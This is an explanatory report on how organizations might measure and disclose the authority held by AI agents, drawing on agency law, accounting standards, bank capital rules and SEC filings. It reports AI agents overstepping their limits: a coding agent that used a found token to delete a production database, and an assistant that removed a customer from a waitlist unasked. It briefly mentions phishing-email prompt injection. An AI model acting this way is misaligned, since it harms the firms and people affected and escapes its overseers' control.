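# Measuring and disclosing the authority that organizations delegate to AI agents

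## What authority an AI agent holds and why it can go uncounted

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools without a person approving each one. For example, an agent can pay a refund, while an ordinary chatbot can only explain the refund policy. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats the January 2025 release of OpenAI's Operator as the turning point. Operator could order groceries or book a flight by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Companies now use agents to settle customer complaints, schedule job interviews, reorder stock and write software.

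Delegated authority is what an organization allows an AI agent to do on its behalf, and it comes mostly in three forms. A spending limit caps how much the agent may spend or commit, per purchase or per month. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. Write access is permission to change what a system stores, such as a price, a customer record or the code of a live website, whereas read access only lets the holder view it.

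These forms of authority have no common unit. Spending limits are measured in dollars. A credential gives access to an account, which may have one entitlement (a single recorded permission for that account on one system) or several hundred. Write access has no dollar amount attached, but it can matter more than a spending limit. For example, an agent that cannot make payments but can edit suppliers' bank details could redirect next month's payments to a stranger.

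### How authority reaches an agent

The tidiest way to give an agent authority is to give it its own account. The IT department creates the account, assigns permissions to it, and can later list or withdraw them under the agent's name.

It is often quicker for an employee to lend the agent an existing account. The employee may use a consent screen to give the agent a token that works only for the calendar, or may hand over the whole login. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a physician whose agent enters a telemedicine portal with the physician's basic credentials. The portal cannot distinguish the agent from the physician, so it opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process. South and colleagues worry about the diagnosis that follows. The shared login also makes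 the agent hard to count, because the portal's list of accounts includes the physician but not the agent.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and several programs may share one. The IT vendor Stanfield IT warns that an agent running on such an account can reach every system the account can. Anyone who manipulates the agent can reach those systems too. The list of the account's entitlements may be accurate without showing how many agents use the account, and whoever chose the entitlements probably had an older, simpler program in mind.

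Authority can also pass from one agent to another. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, notes that agents sometimes create subagents for complex work, within goals and permissions that people set. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that an agent can hand work to a human. Kolt explains that under the common law, a human agent can typically appoint a subagent only with reason to believe that the principal consents, or in emergencies and similar unforeseen circumstances. Software has no such default, so whether a subagent receives part or all of its parent's authority depends on how someone built the system. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, call passing on only part of the authority "attenuation". They note that some of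 the conditions on a grant are often lost as authority moves between systems.

### What an agent may do and what it can do

A policy might permit an AI agent to do one task while the systems around it let it do twenty others. An agent's effective authority is everything it can in fact do, including what it can do through inherited permissions, shared credentials and other agents it can direct. The gap between permission and power is much older than software. Kolt quotes the fiduciary law scholar Tamar Frankel, who pointed out in 1983 that people with delegated power can use it for more purposes than they are allowed to.

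Suppose a traveller pastes credit-card details into an agent's instructions and tells it to keep to a budget. The agent has permission to spend only the budgeted amount, but its effective authority is greater because it can use the card to overspend if it fails to follow the instruction or someone tricks it. South and colleagues would prefer a booking service to store the card and enforce an explicit limit, so that the agent's effective authority matches its permission.

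*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it hit a credential problem. It found a token for the firm's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. An inventory of the authority PocketOS meant to grant would presumably have listed only the staging environment, and so missed the agent's ability to delete production data.

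Sometimes people are surprised that an account has write access at all, and few would describe a gym login as power over other members' bookings. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse.

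Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are less worried. They argue that software interfaces already confine agents, arguably more firmly than the law disciplines a human, because an agent can only ask a server for what its operator has chosen to offer. This argument has considerable merit, and it suggests measuring authority first at the interfaces that enforce limits, then in the memos that announce them. But an interface checks the credential, so it did not stop the agent at PocketOS, which used a working one.

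The authority an agent holds also differs from the authority it uses. An agent allowed to spend $20,000 a month may have spent only $3,000 a month all year. Its payment history shows the $3,000 spent each month, but no ledger records the other $17,000, because the agent hasn't spent it. Accountants face a similar problem with contingent liabilities, which are obligations that may arise depending on an uncertain future event.

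The unused part of an agent's authority matters most when an outsider gains control of the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of attackers who hide instructions in phishing emails so that an email-monitoring agent downloads malware. Such attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the permissions the agent normally uses. CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, which co-published the guidance, lists privilege escalation, or gaining permissions beyond those granted, among the new risks.

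### Why the company answers for its agent

A company could shrug at this if an agent's acts were the agent's own problem. They generally aren't, though lawyers disagree about why.

The traditional source on authority is the common law of agency. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of that law, describes a principal, an agent who acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the third parties the agent deals with. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a law firm's briefing, lists the ways an agent's act can bind the principal. An agent has actual authority when the principal has told it, expressly or by implication, that it may act. It has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct has led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. The principal ratifies an act by accepting it or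 its benefits afterwards, knowing the material facts.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from a Syracuse University law journal, discusses a customer-service chatbot that offered a customer a discount code the business did not recognize. The bot's scripts amount to its actual authority, but the business may also give it apparent authority by placing it in the official customer-service channel. The owner in that dispute cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who instead honoured the wrong prices that AI software had quoted, which is roughly how ratification works in ordinary business.

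The most commonly cited case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied well within the 90 days and got no refund.

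Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and the airline was responsible for everything on that website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

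*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and establishes less than its fame suggests. Rivers treated the matter as negligent misrepresentation, a failure to take reasonable care that what a company tells its customers is accurate, and did not rely on apparent authority. The case still shows a problem with measuring an agent's authority by its spending limit. Nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot could spend money or change a fare, so a register of spending limits would have listed its limit as zero, even though what it told a customer cost the airline money.

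Scholars still dispute whether an AI agent can be an agent in the legal sense. According to the Restatement, computer programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus and cites scholars on both sides. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, keeps to the instrumentality view but thinks apparent authority could still be a basis for liability when a company holds a tool out to the public. Mik (2026) doubts this in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, arguing that a shopper on a website may not perceive a principal and a separate agent, and that if the software is a tool, its user is liable without agency law. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance*, a British law firm's note, also treats the system as an instrument whose user is bound by the terms it accepts.

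A company tends to pay whether the law treats its AI system as an agent or as a tool, but the choice could change how much. Simon Chesterman, quoted by Kolt, observes that under agency law a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The user of a tool has no obvious equivalent defence. If the tool view prevails, a company's liability would seem to depend on what its agents can do, and the limits in its own policy would be a weak defence.

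US statutes settle only part of this. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its force merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that the courts must decide when attribution is appropriate. A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but allows other defences, such as foreseeability. According to Venable, US courts have not yet ruled definitively on whether a company is responsible for an agent that exceeds its defined limits.

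Much the same question arose in a dispute in North Carolina. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, reports that Laura Mack owed $4,000 in rent and received an email from the leasing office agreeing to payment on November 30. Days later, she received an eviction notice. The landlord's AI agent had written the email and signed it with the name of the apartment complex. The landlord says this happened without its knowledge. Mack has gone to court to reverse the eviction.

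Other parties may share liability for an agent's actions. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that a screening tool from the software firm Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A company also cannot delegate permission it does not have. In March 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*, a federal court found that Perplexity's shopping agent may have broken anti-hacking law by entering Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes, even though the customer had authorized it. The court's injunction is on hold pending appeal, according to Baker McKenzie.

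### Who holds which record

In a hypothetical example, the warehouse team at a wholesale distributor sets up an agent to reorder stock. Finance gives it a purchasing card with a limit of $20,000 a month. IT runs it under a service account that two older programs already use and that has write access to supplier records. The warehouse manager, in a hurry, connects a work mailbox so that the agent can email suppliers. When the agent is busy, it starts a sub-agent that compares prices and places orders on the same card.

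Finance has a record of one card and its limit. IT has a record of one account and its entitlements, but no dollar figures for them. The warehouse team knows what the agent is for, but perhaps nobody recorded its access to the mailbox, and no list includes the sub-agent. Each of these records could be correct and up to date, yet the finance director would not learn from any of them that the agent can promise a supplier a large order in the manager's name, or misdirect a payment by changing an account number. An access review, the periodic check in which a responsible person confirms or removes each account's entitlements, might well approve the service account without examining the card, the mailbox or the sub-agent.

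Real companies are likely to be messier than this one. Venable thinks managing the legal risk of agents takes more coordination than most organizations are structured to provide. Bucci and Lu note that a chain of delegation may cross several services and organizations, each with its own records. People also forget what they have set up. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's comparison between space junk and agents that nobody can trace or switch off.

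Baker McKenzie advises companies to know what authority their agents have, and the distributor would have to settle three questions to follow that advice. The first is what to count. Limits on paper are easy to list but can omit the authority that leads to the damage, while effective authority includes it but takes investigation to establish. The second is how to add the items up when only some are in dollars, and when the agent and its sub-agent draw on the same $20,000. The third is whom to tell. The distributor's managers need the total in order to change it, auditors and investors may need it to judge the company, and a supplier who receives an email in the warehouse manager's name would want to know how much the sender can actually promise.

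## Accounting rules for obligations that may never arise

Companies have long had to report on money they may never pay out. A manufacturer might lose a lawsuit, or a parent company might have to repay a loan it guaranteed. The distributor in the warehouse example faces a similar problem because its reordering agent is allowed to spend up to $20,000 a month but could easily spend much less. Under some accounting rules, companies sort possible payments by likelihood and leave out the unlikely ones. Under others, they must report the largest amount that could fall due, even when nobody expects to pay it.

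### Sorting possible payments by likelihood

The main international rule is the International Accounting Standards Board's (IASB's) *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37). Listed companies in most countries outside the United States follow the IASB's standards. Under IAS 37, a company puts an uncertain debt on its balance sheet as a "provision" if it already has an obligation because of a past event, will probably have to give up money or other resources to settle it, and can estimate the amount reliably.

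"Probable" here means more likely than not. The obligation can come from a contract or a law, or it can be "constructive", meaning that the company's past practice or public statements have led others to expect it to meet a responsibility. A shop that always refunds unhappy customers may have a constructive obligation to keep doing so for goods it has already sold, even if no law requires it.

An uncertain obligation that fails one of these conditions may still be a contingent liability. A contingent liability stays off the balance sheet, but the company describes it in the notes to the accounts and, where practicable, estimates its financial effect. If the chance of paying is remote, the company can leave it out of the notes too.

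The American rule, ASC 450, comes from a 1975 standard on contingencies. PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), an exhibit in the US auditing rules, reprints the original wording. A future event is "probable" if it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if the chance is anywhere in between. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* points out that these definitions contain no percentages. A 55% chance would pass the IAS 37 test, but an American company would have to judge whether 55% counts as "likely".

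| Chance of having to pay | IAS 37 | ASC 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable, with a usable estimate | Provision on the balance sheet | Loss booked in the accounts |
| Probable, with no usable estimate | Disclosure in the notes (extremely rare) | Disclosure, stating that no estimate is possible |
| Less than probable, more than remote | Disclosure in the notes | Disclosure, with an estimate or range if possible |
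| Remote | Nothing | Nothing, with exceptions such as guarantees |

The 1975 text gives the example of a company in a tax dispute. The company will probably have to pay $2 million, and may have to pay another $8 million if a court rules against it on a disputed point. It books the $2 million as a loss now, and discloses the other $8 million if there is a reasonable possibility of paying it. Booking the loss does not set any cash aside. Deloitte quotes the US rules on this point because people often mistake an accounting "reserve" for cash set aside.

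Small risks can also add up to a probable one. Under IAS 37, a company with thousands of product warranties judges the likelihood of payment for the whole group, since some customer will almost certainly make a claim. In the standard's example, repairs would cost 1 million if every product sold had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one. The company expects 75% of products to have no defect, 20% to have a minor one and 5% a major one:

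(75% × 0) + (20% × 1 million) + (5% × 4 million) = 400,000

The same arithmetic could apply to a company whose AI agent has answered 100,000 customers. Few of those answers will cost the company anything, but it may be probable that some will. The provision would cover only answers the agent has already given.

The IASB is revising IAS 37 and published proposals in November 2024. Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvement to IAS 37* lists their three topics as the test for a present obligation, the costs that go into a provision, and the interest rate for discounting future payments. A second note from the firm, *Targeted improvements to IAS 37*, explains that companies would book some provisions earlier. For example, a company that owes a tax only if its revenue passes a threshold currently books the tax when it crosses the threshold, but under the proposals it would build up the cost as it earns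 revenue toward the threshold.

The proposals are not final. At its meeting on November 18, 2026, the IASB (2026) was still making tentative decisions, including on government levies and on how companies would switch to the new rules. The proposals seem unlikely to change much for AI agents, because a company would still need a past event that exposes it to a payment to record a liability, and an unspent limit mostly concerns the company's future actions.

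### Why unused authority is probably not a contingent liability

The distributor's unspent $20,000 arguably fits the IAS 37 definition. Issuing the card is a past event, and whether the company will owe anything depends on what the agent orders, which is uncertain. The outcome is also not wholly within the company's control, because an attacker might choose the orders.

The argument fails because the company doesn't yet have even a possible obligation to anyone. Under IAS 37, an obligation is always owed to another party. Even a board decision creates no constructive obligation until the company has told the people affected in enough detail for them to rely on it. The agent's limit involves only the distributor, its software and its card issuer. A supplier has no claim on the distributor merely because the agent could have placed an order.

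Telling the suppliers about the limit wouldn't change this. In March 2024 the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about the IASB's standards, considered a maker of household products that had publicly promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 60% and to offset the rest from a later date. The Committee concluded that the promise might create a constructive obligation, but that the company would have no liability to record until it had emitted the gases it had promised to offset. It compared the company to one with a published policy of cleaning up land it contaminates, which has nothing to clean up until it contaminates some land. By the same reasoning, a distributor that announced its agent's limit would owe nothing until the agent bought something.

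Even after the agent orders $20,000 of stock, the distributor might have nothing to report under IAS 37. The standard notes that companies can cancel many routine purchase orders without paying compensation, in which case there is no obligation. It also excludes contracts that neither side has begun to perform, unless the contract has become "onerous", meaning that it will cost the company more than it brings in. Once the goods arrive, the bill is an ordinary debt to the supplier.

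The American definition is broader, so the argument is more likely to succeed under it. ASC 450 covers any existing condition that involves uncertainty about a possible loss, including the loss of an asset. The 1975 text mentions an uninsured asset as a loss contingency that already exists at the date of the accounts. An agent with write access to a production database is somewhat similar, because the company is exposed to a possible loss even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

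Meeting the definition only means that the company must apply the likelihood test, though. KPMG, another accounting firm, sets out that test as a decision tree whose first question is whether the company may already have incurred a liability by the reporting date. For an unused limit the answer is no, so the company makes no entry and no disclosure. Similarly, if the uninsured warehouse burns down after the year-end but before the company publishes its accounts, the company may have to disclose the fire, but it does not book the loss in the old year.

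An agent's past actions, however, can create a possible obligation. Air Canada had one while Jake Moffatt's claim was pending, because of what its chatbot had told him, although C$812.02 was too small a sum to appear in an airline's accounts. Under US rules, a company need not disclose a claim if the potential claimant has shown no awareness of it, unless the claim will probably be made and has a reasonable possibility of succeeding. A company whose agent had misquoted prices to hundreds of customers might therefore not mention it in the notes to its accounts until some of them complained.

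Calling unused authority a contingent liability would therefore probably be wrong under IAS 37 and achieve little under ASC 450. The rules for guarantees and credit lines are a better guide because they start from what a company has put at risk rather than from a loss it may already have suffered.

### Rules that call for the maximum amount

A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else doesn't. In the United States, ASC 460 governs how companies account for guarantees, and PwC's *Guarantees* summarizes what they must disclose. Most importantly, the guarantor must disclose the maximum amount it could have to pay, even if the chance of paying anything is remote. It may not subtract collateral or money it could recover from others, which it must describe separately.

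Suppose a company guarantees a customer's $5 million bank loan and could seize $3 million of the customer's property if it had to pay. The customer is in excellent financial health, so under the usual likelihood test the company could leave the guarantee out of its notes. Under ASC 460, the company must disclose the full $5 million, without subtracting the collateral, and mention the collateral as well.

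ASC 460 also requires a company to disclose when the terms of a guarantee set no limit. If there is a limit but the company cannot estimate it, the company must disclose that and explain why. Similar rules would be useful for write access, because a register of spending limits might list the distributor's access to supplier bank details as zero, when "no stated limit" would be closer to the truth.

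Another IASB standard, IFRS 7, takes a similar approach to credit risk, the risk that someone who owes a company money will fail to pay. The company discloses its maximum exposure before counting any collateral. For a guarantee, this is the most it could have to pay. For a loan that a bank has promised but the customer has not yet drawn, it is normally the full amount if the bank cannot withdraw its promise, or can do so only after a serious worsening in circumstances, because nobody knows how much the customer will draw. According to IFRS 7, these figures may be significantly greater than the liability on the balance sheet.

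IFRS 7 has several other provisions that would suit AI agents. A company must provide further information if its year-end figure doesn't represent the year as a whole. Without such a rule, a company could understate its agents' authority by cutting their limits on December 31 and restoring them on January 2. Companies must also disclose concentrations of risk, such as a large share of lending to one region. For agents, a similar concentration might be twenty of them using one credential.

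A company that has issued a guarantee must enter the maximum amount in the earliest period in which anyone could call on it. Under the same rule, the distributor's full $20,000 monthly limit would go in the first month, because its agent could spend it all today. Over a year, the same card allows $240,000 of spending. A figure for an agent's maximum exposure, meaning the most that could be lost or committed if all its authority were used, therefore makes sense only with a stated period.

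Guarantees resemble an agent's authority more than lawsuits do. With either a guarantee or an agent, the company has given someone or something else the power to cause a payment up to some amount, and much of that power may go unused. But the two also differ in important ways, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion.

The agent's limit is less of a burden than a guarantee, because the distributor can cancel the agent's card at any time, while a company cannot take back at will the right that a guarantee gives an outsider. ASC 460 excludes a company's guarantees of its own future performance. Since an agent acts for the company itself, the rule offers a model for agents but does not cover them.

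When an agent spends a company's money, the company often gets something in return. If the reordering agent spends its whole $20,000, the distributor has $20,000 worth of stock, though perhaps more than it wanted. A guarantor that has to pay, by contrast, gets only a claim on a borrower who has just failed to repay a loan. The maximum therefore overstates the likely loss from an agent that buys too much, although it would be about right if a thief took over the agent.

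Finally, the guarantor knows what it has signed, because a guarantee is a written contract that usually states an amount. IFRS 7 also relies partly on information that senior managers already receive, but the distributor's managers have no such total.

### Why a cancellable credit line still counts

Bank regulators have gone further and quantified unused borrowing power. The Basel Committee (2025), which sets international standards for bank supervision, requires banks to hold capital against their lending. Capital is money from shareholders and similar investors that can absorb losses. An undrawn credit line is not yet a loan, so the bank multiplies the undrawn amount by a "credit conversion factor" to get an equivalent loan amount.

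Most commitments have a factor of 40%. A $1 million undrawn line therefore counts as:

$1,000,000 × 40% = $400,000

If the bank can cancel the line unconditionally, at any time and without notice, the factor is 10%:

$1,000,000 × 10% = $100,000

For a company without a credit rating, a bank typically counts this entire equivalent loan as risky. At the basic 8% minimum, it needs $32,000 of capital for the ordinary line and $8,000 for the cancellable one, compared with $80,000 if the customer had drawn the full $1 million.

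Banks counted cancellable lines as zero under the earlier rules, according to *Implementing Basel 3 final (EU, UK and US)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance. A bank can always refuse to lend on such a line, but this only helps if it cancels in time. A customer in trouble may draw the money before the bank notices, and a bank may hesitate to cut off a customer it hopes to keep. The Basel Committee tells national supervisors to look for practical constraints on cancellation and to consider a higher factor where they find them.

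The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. A company can revoke a credential whenever it likes, but the agent may already have used it. PocketOS could presumably have revoked the token that its coding agent found if anyone had known in time. Authority that a company can withdraw is safer than authority it can't, but a measure of delegated authority should still give it some weight.

The Basel Committee lets national regulators exempt certain business credit lines if the bank charges no fee for them, the customer must apply each time it wants money, the bank is free to refuse, and the bank checks the customer's creditworthiness immediately before each decision. The software equivalent would be a system that can only propose purchases, each of which a person then examines. Such a system would count as having zero delegated authority, and it would not be an AI agent in the sense used here. Approving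 every request without reading it would not meet the spirit of the exemption, because the bank must make a real check before it decides.

Regulators disagree about how much credit to count beyond what a bank has legally promised. Clifford Chance notes that the March 2026 US proposal would count credit arrangements under which the bank has no duty to lend, and would treat them as cancellable lines. The EU rules also count "unadvised" limits, which a bank sets internally without telling the customer. If a bank tells a customer that its limit is $1 million but has internally approved $1.5 million, the EU rules use $1.5 million, while the UK's new rules will use the $1 million the customer knows about.

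The EU rule comes quite close to counting an internal permission as exposure. The customer has no right to the extra $500,000, but the bank's measured exposure includes it because the bank may well let the customer have the money. The analogy with agents is imperfect because the bank already has a commitment to an outside customer. Still, the rule weakens the objection that a permission can't matter to outsiders until someone has promised them something.

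The 10% factor is not yet fully in force. The EU adopted it from January 2025 but is phasing it in, so a cancellable line still counts as zero until the end of 2029. The $1 million line will count as $25,000 in 2030 and reach $100,000 in 2033. The UK rules start on January 1, 2027, and the US rules have no start date. The cancellable line already counts at 10% in the leverage ratio, a simpler check that compares a bank's capital with its total exposure.

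Using the conversion factors to report the distributor's unused $20,000 as $2,000 would be a mistake, because an attacker who takes over one agent can use all of its authority. The factors suit a bank with thousands of credit lines, since only some customers will draw heavily at once. Clifford Chance notes that they do not apply to the rules that cap a bank's exposure to a single borrower, where one large loss is the main worry.

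Sorting agents by how easily they could use their authority seems more promising than multiplying that authority by a percentage. According to PwC's *EBA's final RTS on off-balance sheet items and unconditionally cancellable commitments*, the European Banking Authority sorts credit lines partly by how freely the borrower can draw and whether some other event has to happen first. A company could similarly separate an agent that can pay at any time from one that can pay only after a customer returns goods, without claiming to know the right percentage for each.

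### Counting the same money once

A maximum is useful only if the company adds it up correctly. The distributor's agent and sub-agent share one $20,000 card. Adding their limits gives a gross authority (the sum of all limits before removing overlap) of $40,000, but the card will pay out only $20,000. The extra $20,000 comes from double counting the card's limit.

Corporate groups face this problem whenever they prepare accounts. IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidated financial statements, requires a parent company to present itself and its subsidiaries as if they were one company, so the group's accounts leave out balances and transactions between them. If a parent lends $3 million to its subsidiary, the parent's own books show $3 million owed to it and the subsidiary's show a $3 million debt. The group's accounts show neither, because the group can't owe money to itself.

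PwC gives an example from the US rules that is closer to delegated authority, in which disclosure of a guarantee depends on which entities the accounts cover. A parent, FSP Corp, guarantees a bank loan to its subsidiary, Sub Co. FSP Corp's consolidated accounts need not disclose the guarantee, because they already report the loan as the group's own debt. If FSP Corp publishes accounts for the parent alone, it must disclose the guarantee in them, because the loan does not appear there.

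For the distributor as a whole, the sub-agent does not increase the amount the card can pay out. A report on the sub-agent alone should still show $20,000, the amount it could spend. If the sub-agent had its own card, the distributor would have to add that card's limit to its total. Group accountants can tell these two cases apart because they can compare both companies' books.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, collects statistics on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. It has to do this without matching every transaction. *Introduction to the BIS derivatives statistics* (Gruić, Son and von Peter, 2025) explains that dealer banks report their contracts with everyone, including other dealers who also report, so a contract between two dealers appears twice.

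Suppose Dealer A and Dealer B have a $100 million contract with each other, and Dealer A has a $50 million contract with a pension fund that doesn't report. Dealer A reports $150 million and Dealer B reports $100 million, for a total of $250 million. The BIS halves the $200 million that the dealers reported for their contract with each other and counts the $50 million in full, which gives the correct total of $150 million. Halving everything would give $125 million, which is too low because it includes only half of the pension fund's contract.

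This method doesn't require matching contracts one by one, but the dealers must report which of their contracts are with other dealers. Records of agents' authority would similarly need to label each limit with the card or budget it draws on. The distributor could then count the card once, however many agents used it. Halving the total would work only if exactly two agents shared every limit.

Avoiding double counting also depends on where the boundary of the total is drawn. The BIS publishes some figures that correct for double counting only in contracts between dealers in the same country, and Gruić and colleagues note that countries' shares of global activity can then add up to more than 100%. A company would have the same problem if its warehouse and finance teams each included a shared card in their own totals. Each total could be correct for that team's agents, but adding the two would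 count the card twice.

A correction can also stop working when the market changes. *An outstanding question* (2014), from the derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, warned that central clearing was creating further double counting. In central clearing, a clearing house steps between the two sides of a trade, so one contract becomes two. Halving the total for contracts between dealers doesn't fix this, because the clearing house isn't a dealer. A company that adds an agent to pass orders between its existing agents may likewise have to change how it counts.

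Even without double counting, the total is not a forecast of losses. In June 2025, according to BIS (2025), foreign-exchange derivatives traded directly between parties had a face value of $155 trillion. The gross market value of all derivatives traded this way, roughly what it would cost to replace them at current prices, was only $21.8 trillion. The BIS publishes both measures, along with a third that allows for debts the parties could legally set against each other. A company could likewise publish its agents' gross authority and maximum exposure next to an estimate of residual loss, which is the loss remaining after refunds, reversals and recovery.

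### Whether investors would use the figure

In July 2010 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, proposed expanding the disclosures about possible losses under ASC 450. Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* reports investors' complaints that the existing disclosures were neither adequate nor timely enough to help them judge future payments. The proposal, which the board dropped in 2012, would have required companies to disclose some claims even when the chance of loss was remote.

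Companies do not always follow the existing rules either. Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* reports that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission have often challenged companies that booked a large liability without mentioning the possible loss in earlier filings.

These complaints are good evidence that investors want more disclosure, but weak evidence that they would use it. Investors don't directly pay for longer notes, so they have little reason not to ask for them. Accounting researchers usually test for use by checking whether share prices or borrowing costs respond as strongly to an amount in the notes as to one on the balance sheet. The comparison is hard to interpret because amounts in the notes are often less certain, so a weak response could mean that investors overlooked the figure or that they read it but didn't trust it.

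Figures for agents' authority would have the second problem from the start, since companies have little practice producing them and auditors have little practice checking them. Publishing them might also help attackers. IAS 37 lets a company withhold details in extremely rare cases where disclosure would seriously damage its position in a dispute, although it must still describe the dispute in general terms and explain the omission. A company could reasonably want similar protection for a list of its agents' credentials.

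Calculating the total may help the company's managers more than its shareholders. The distributor's finance director can respond by cancelling a card or removing an agent's access to supplier records, while a shareholder can do little except sell their shares.

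## What companies now tell investors about their agents

A shareholder who wanted to know how much authority a company's AI agents hold would probably start with its annual report, which US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 10-K. The accounting rules govern only the financial statements in that form. In other sections, the company describes its business and its risks, and it could use those sections to disclose authority that its agents hold but have never used.

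### What US law asks for

Such a description is most likely to appear in two parts of the 10-K. Under "risk factors", a company sets out the most significant risks to its business or its shares. In "management's discussion and analysis", its executives explain the year's results and the known uncertainties that could affect future results. Neither part has a dedicated entry for AI agents, so each company has to decide whether its agents matter enough to mention.

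*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, explains that US courts treat information as "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would view it as important. For an event that may never happen, the courts weigh both how likely it is and how large it would be.

This test can cover risks that the accounting rules exclude. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of destroying a company's customer records and wiping out half the company's value. An accountant might call that chance remote and omit it from the notes to the accounts. An investor might still consider the risk important because the loss would be so large.

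Small limits can also add up to something material. Imagine a company that makes $500 million in profit a year and has given each of 2,000 agents its own purchasing card with a limit of $20,000 a month. No manager would call one $20,000 card material to a company of that size. Over a year, though, the cards together allow:

2,000 × $20,000 × 12 = $480 million

Much of that money would buy something useful, but an investor might well want to know that software can commit nearly a year's profit without a person approving each purchase. A company can't tell whether the total is material if it never adds up its agents' spending limits.

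The SEC seems unlikely to demand such a total soon. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would care about and little else. On January 13, 2026, the agency asked for suggestions on how to limit disclosures to material information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). Two months earlier, it had dropped a much-criticized case against the software firm SolarWinds. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security firm HackerOne, thought the SEC was giving up the role of "cyber auditor" but would still punish inaccurate disclosures.

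Applying a materiality standard could also increase disclosure. Strauss and colleagues accept Atkins's principle but argue that companies already have material AI risks they aren't reporting. If they are right, a company with $480 million of unused agent authority might have to disclose it under the existing rules.

### Many companies mention AI risk, but few give details

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) at Maastricht University collected more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They searched the filings for terms such as "AI" and "machine learning" and found about 110,000 matches. They checked 385 of these by hand, and only two were unrelated to artificial intelligence.

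The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, and most of the increase came after 2022. The share that mentioned AI anywhere in the filing rose from 13% to 51%. Large companies may be more likely to list AI as a risk. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis by the software firm Arize AI, which found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies did so in their 2024 reports.

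In their reports for 2024, about 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Only 7% did the reverse. An investor reading a report from the larger group would learn that the company considers AI a risk, but perhaps not whether the company uses it or for what.

The Maastricht researchers then read the 2024 risk disclosures of 50 companies more closely. They chose 20 at random, the 10 largest listed US technology firms, and another 20 at random from companies that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Two of the researchers independently labelled 444 sentences by kind of risk.

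Legal risks came up most often, at an average of 11 sentences per filing, followed by competitive risks at eight. Companies worried about the cost of complying with new laws or about falling behind rivals that adopted AI faster. Much of the wording was so general that almost any company could have used it. Meta, for example, warned that AI might not improve its products or profits. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, was more specific. It said that neither it nor the businesses it invests in could fully check how AI turns inputs into outputs.

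None of the 50 companies mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. The sample was small, so this is limited evidence that such disclosures are rare. Even if one in seven companies with AI disclosures mentioned these risks, a random sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The filings also cover years that ended before, or only shortly after, OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, so many of the companies probably had few agents to report.

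The researchers sorted sentences by type of risk, so their results don't show whether any company stated how many agents it ran, how much those agents could spend, or which systems they could change. Their public search tool can look for any term by company, year and filing section. Someone could use it to search the 10-Ks for 2025 for "agent" near a number or a spending limit. A company's AI policy would count only if it gave a figure for the agents' authority.

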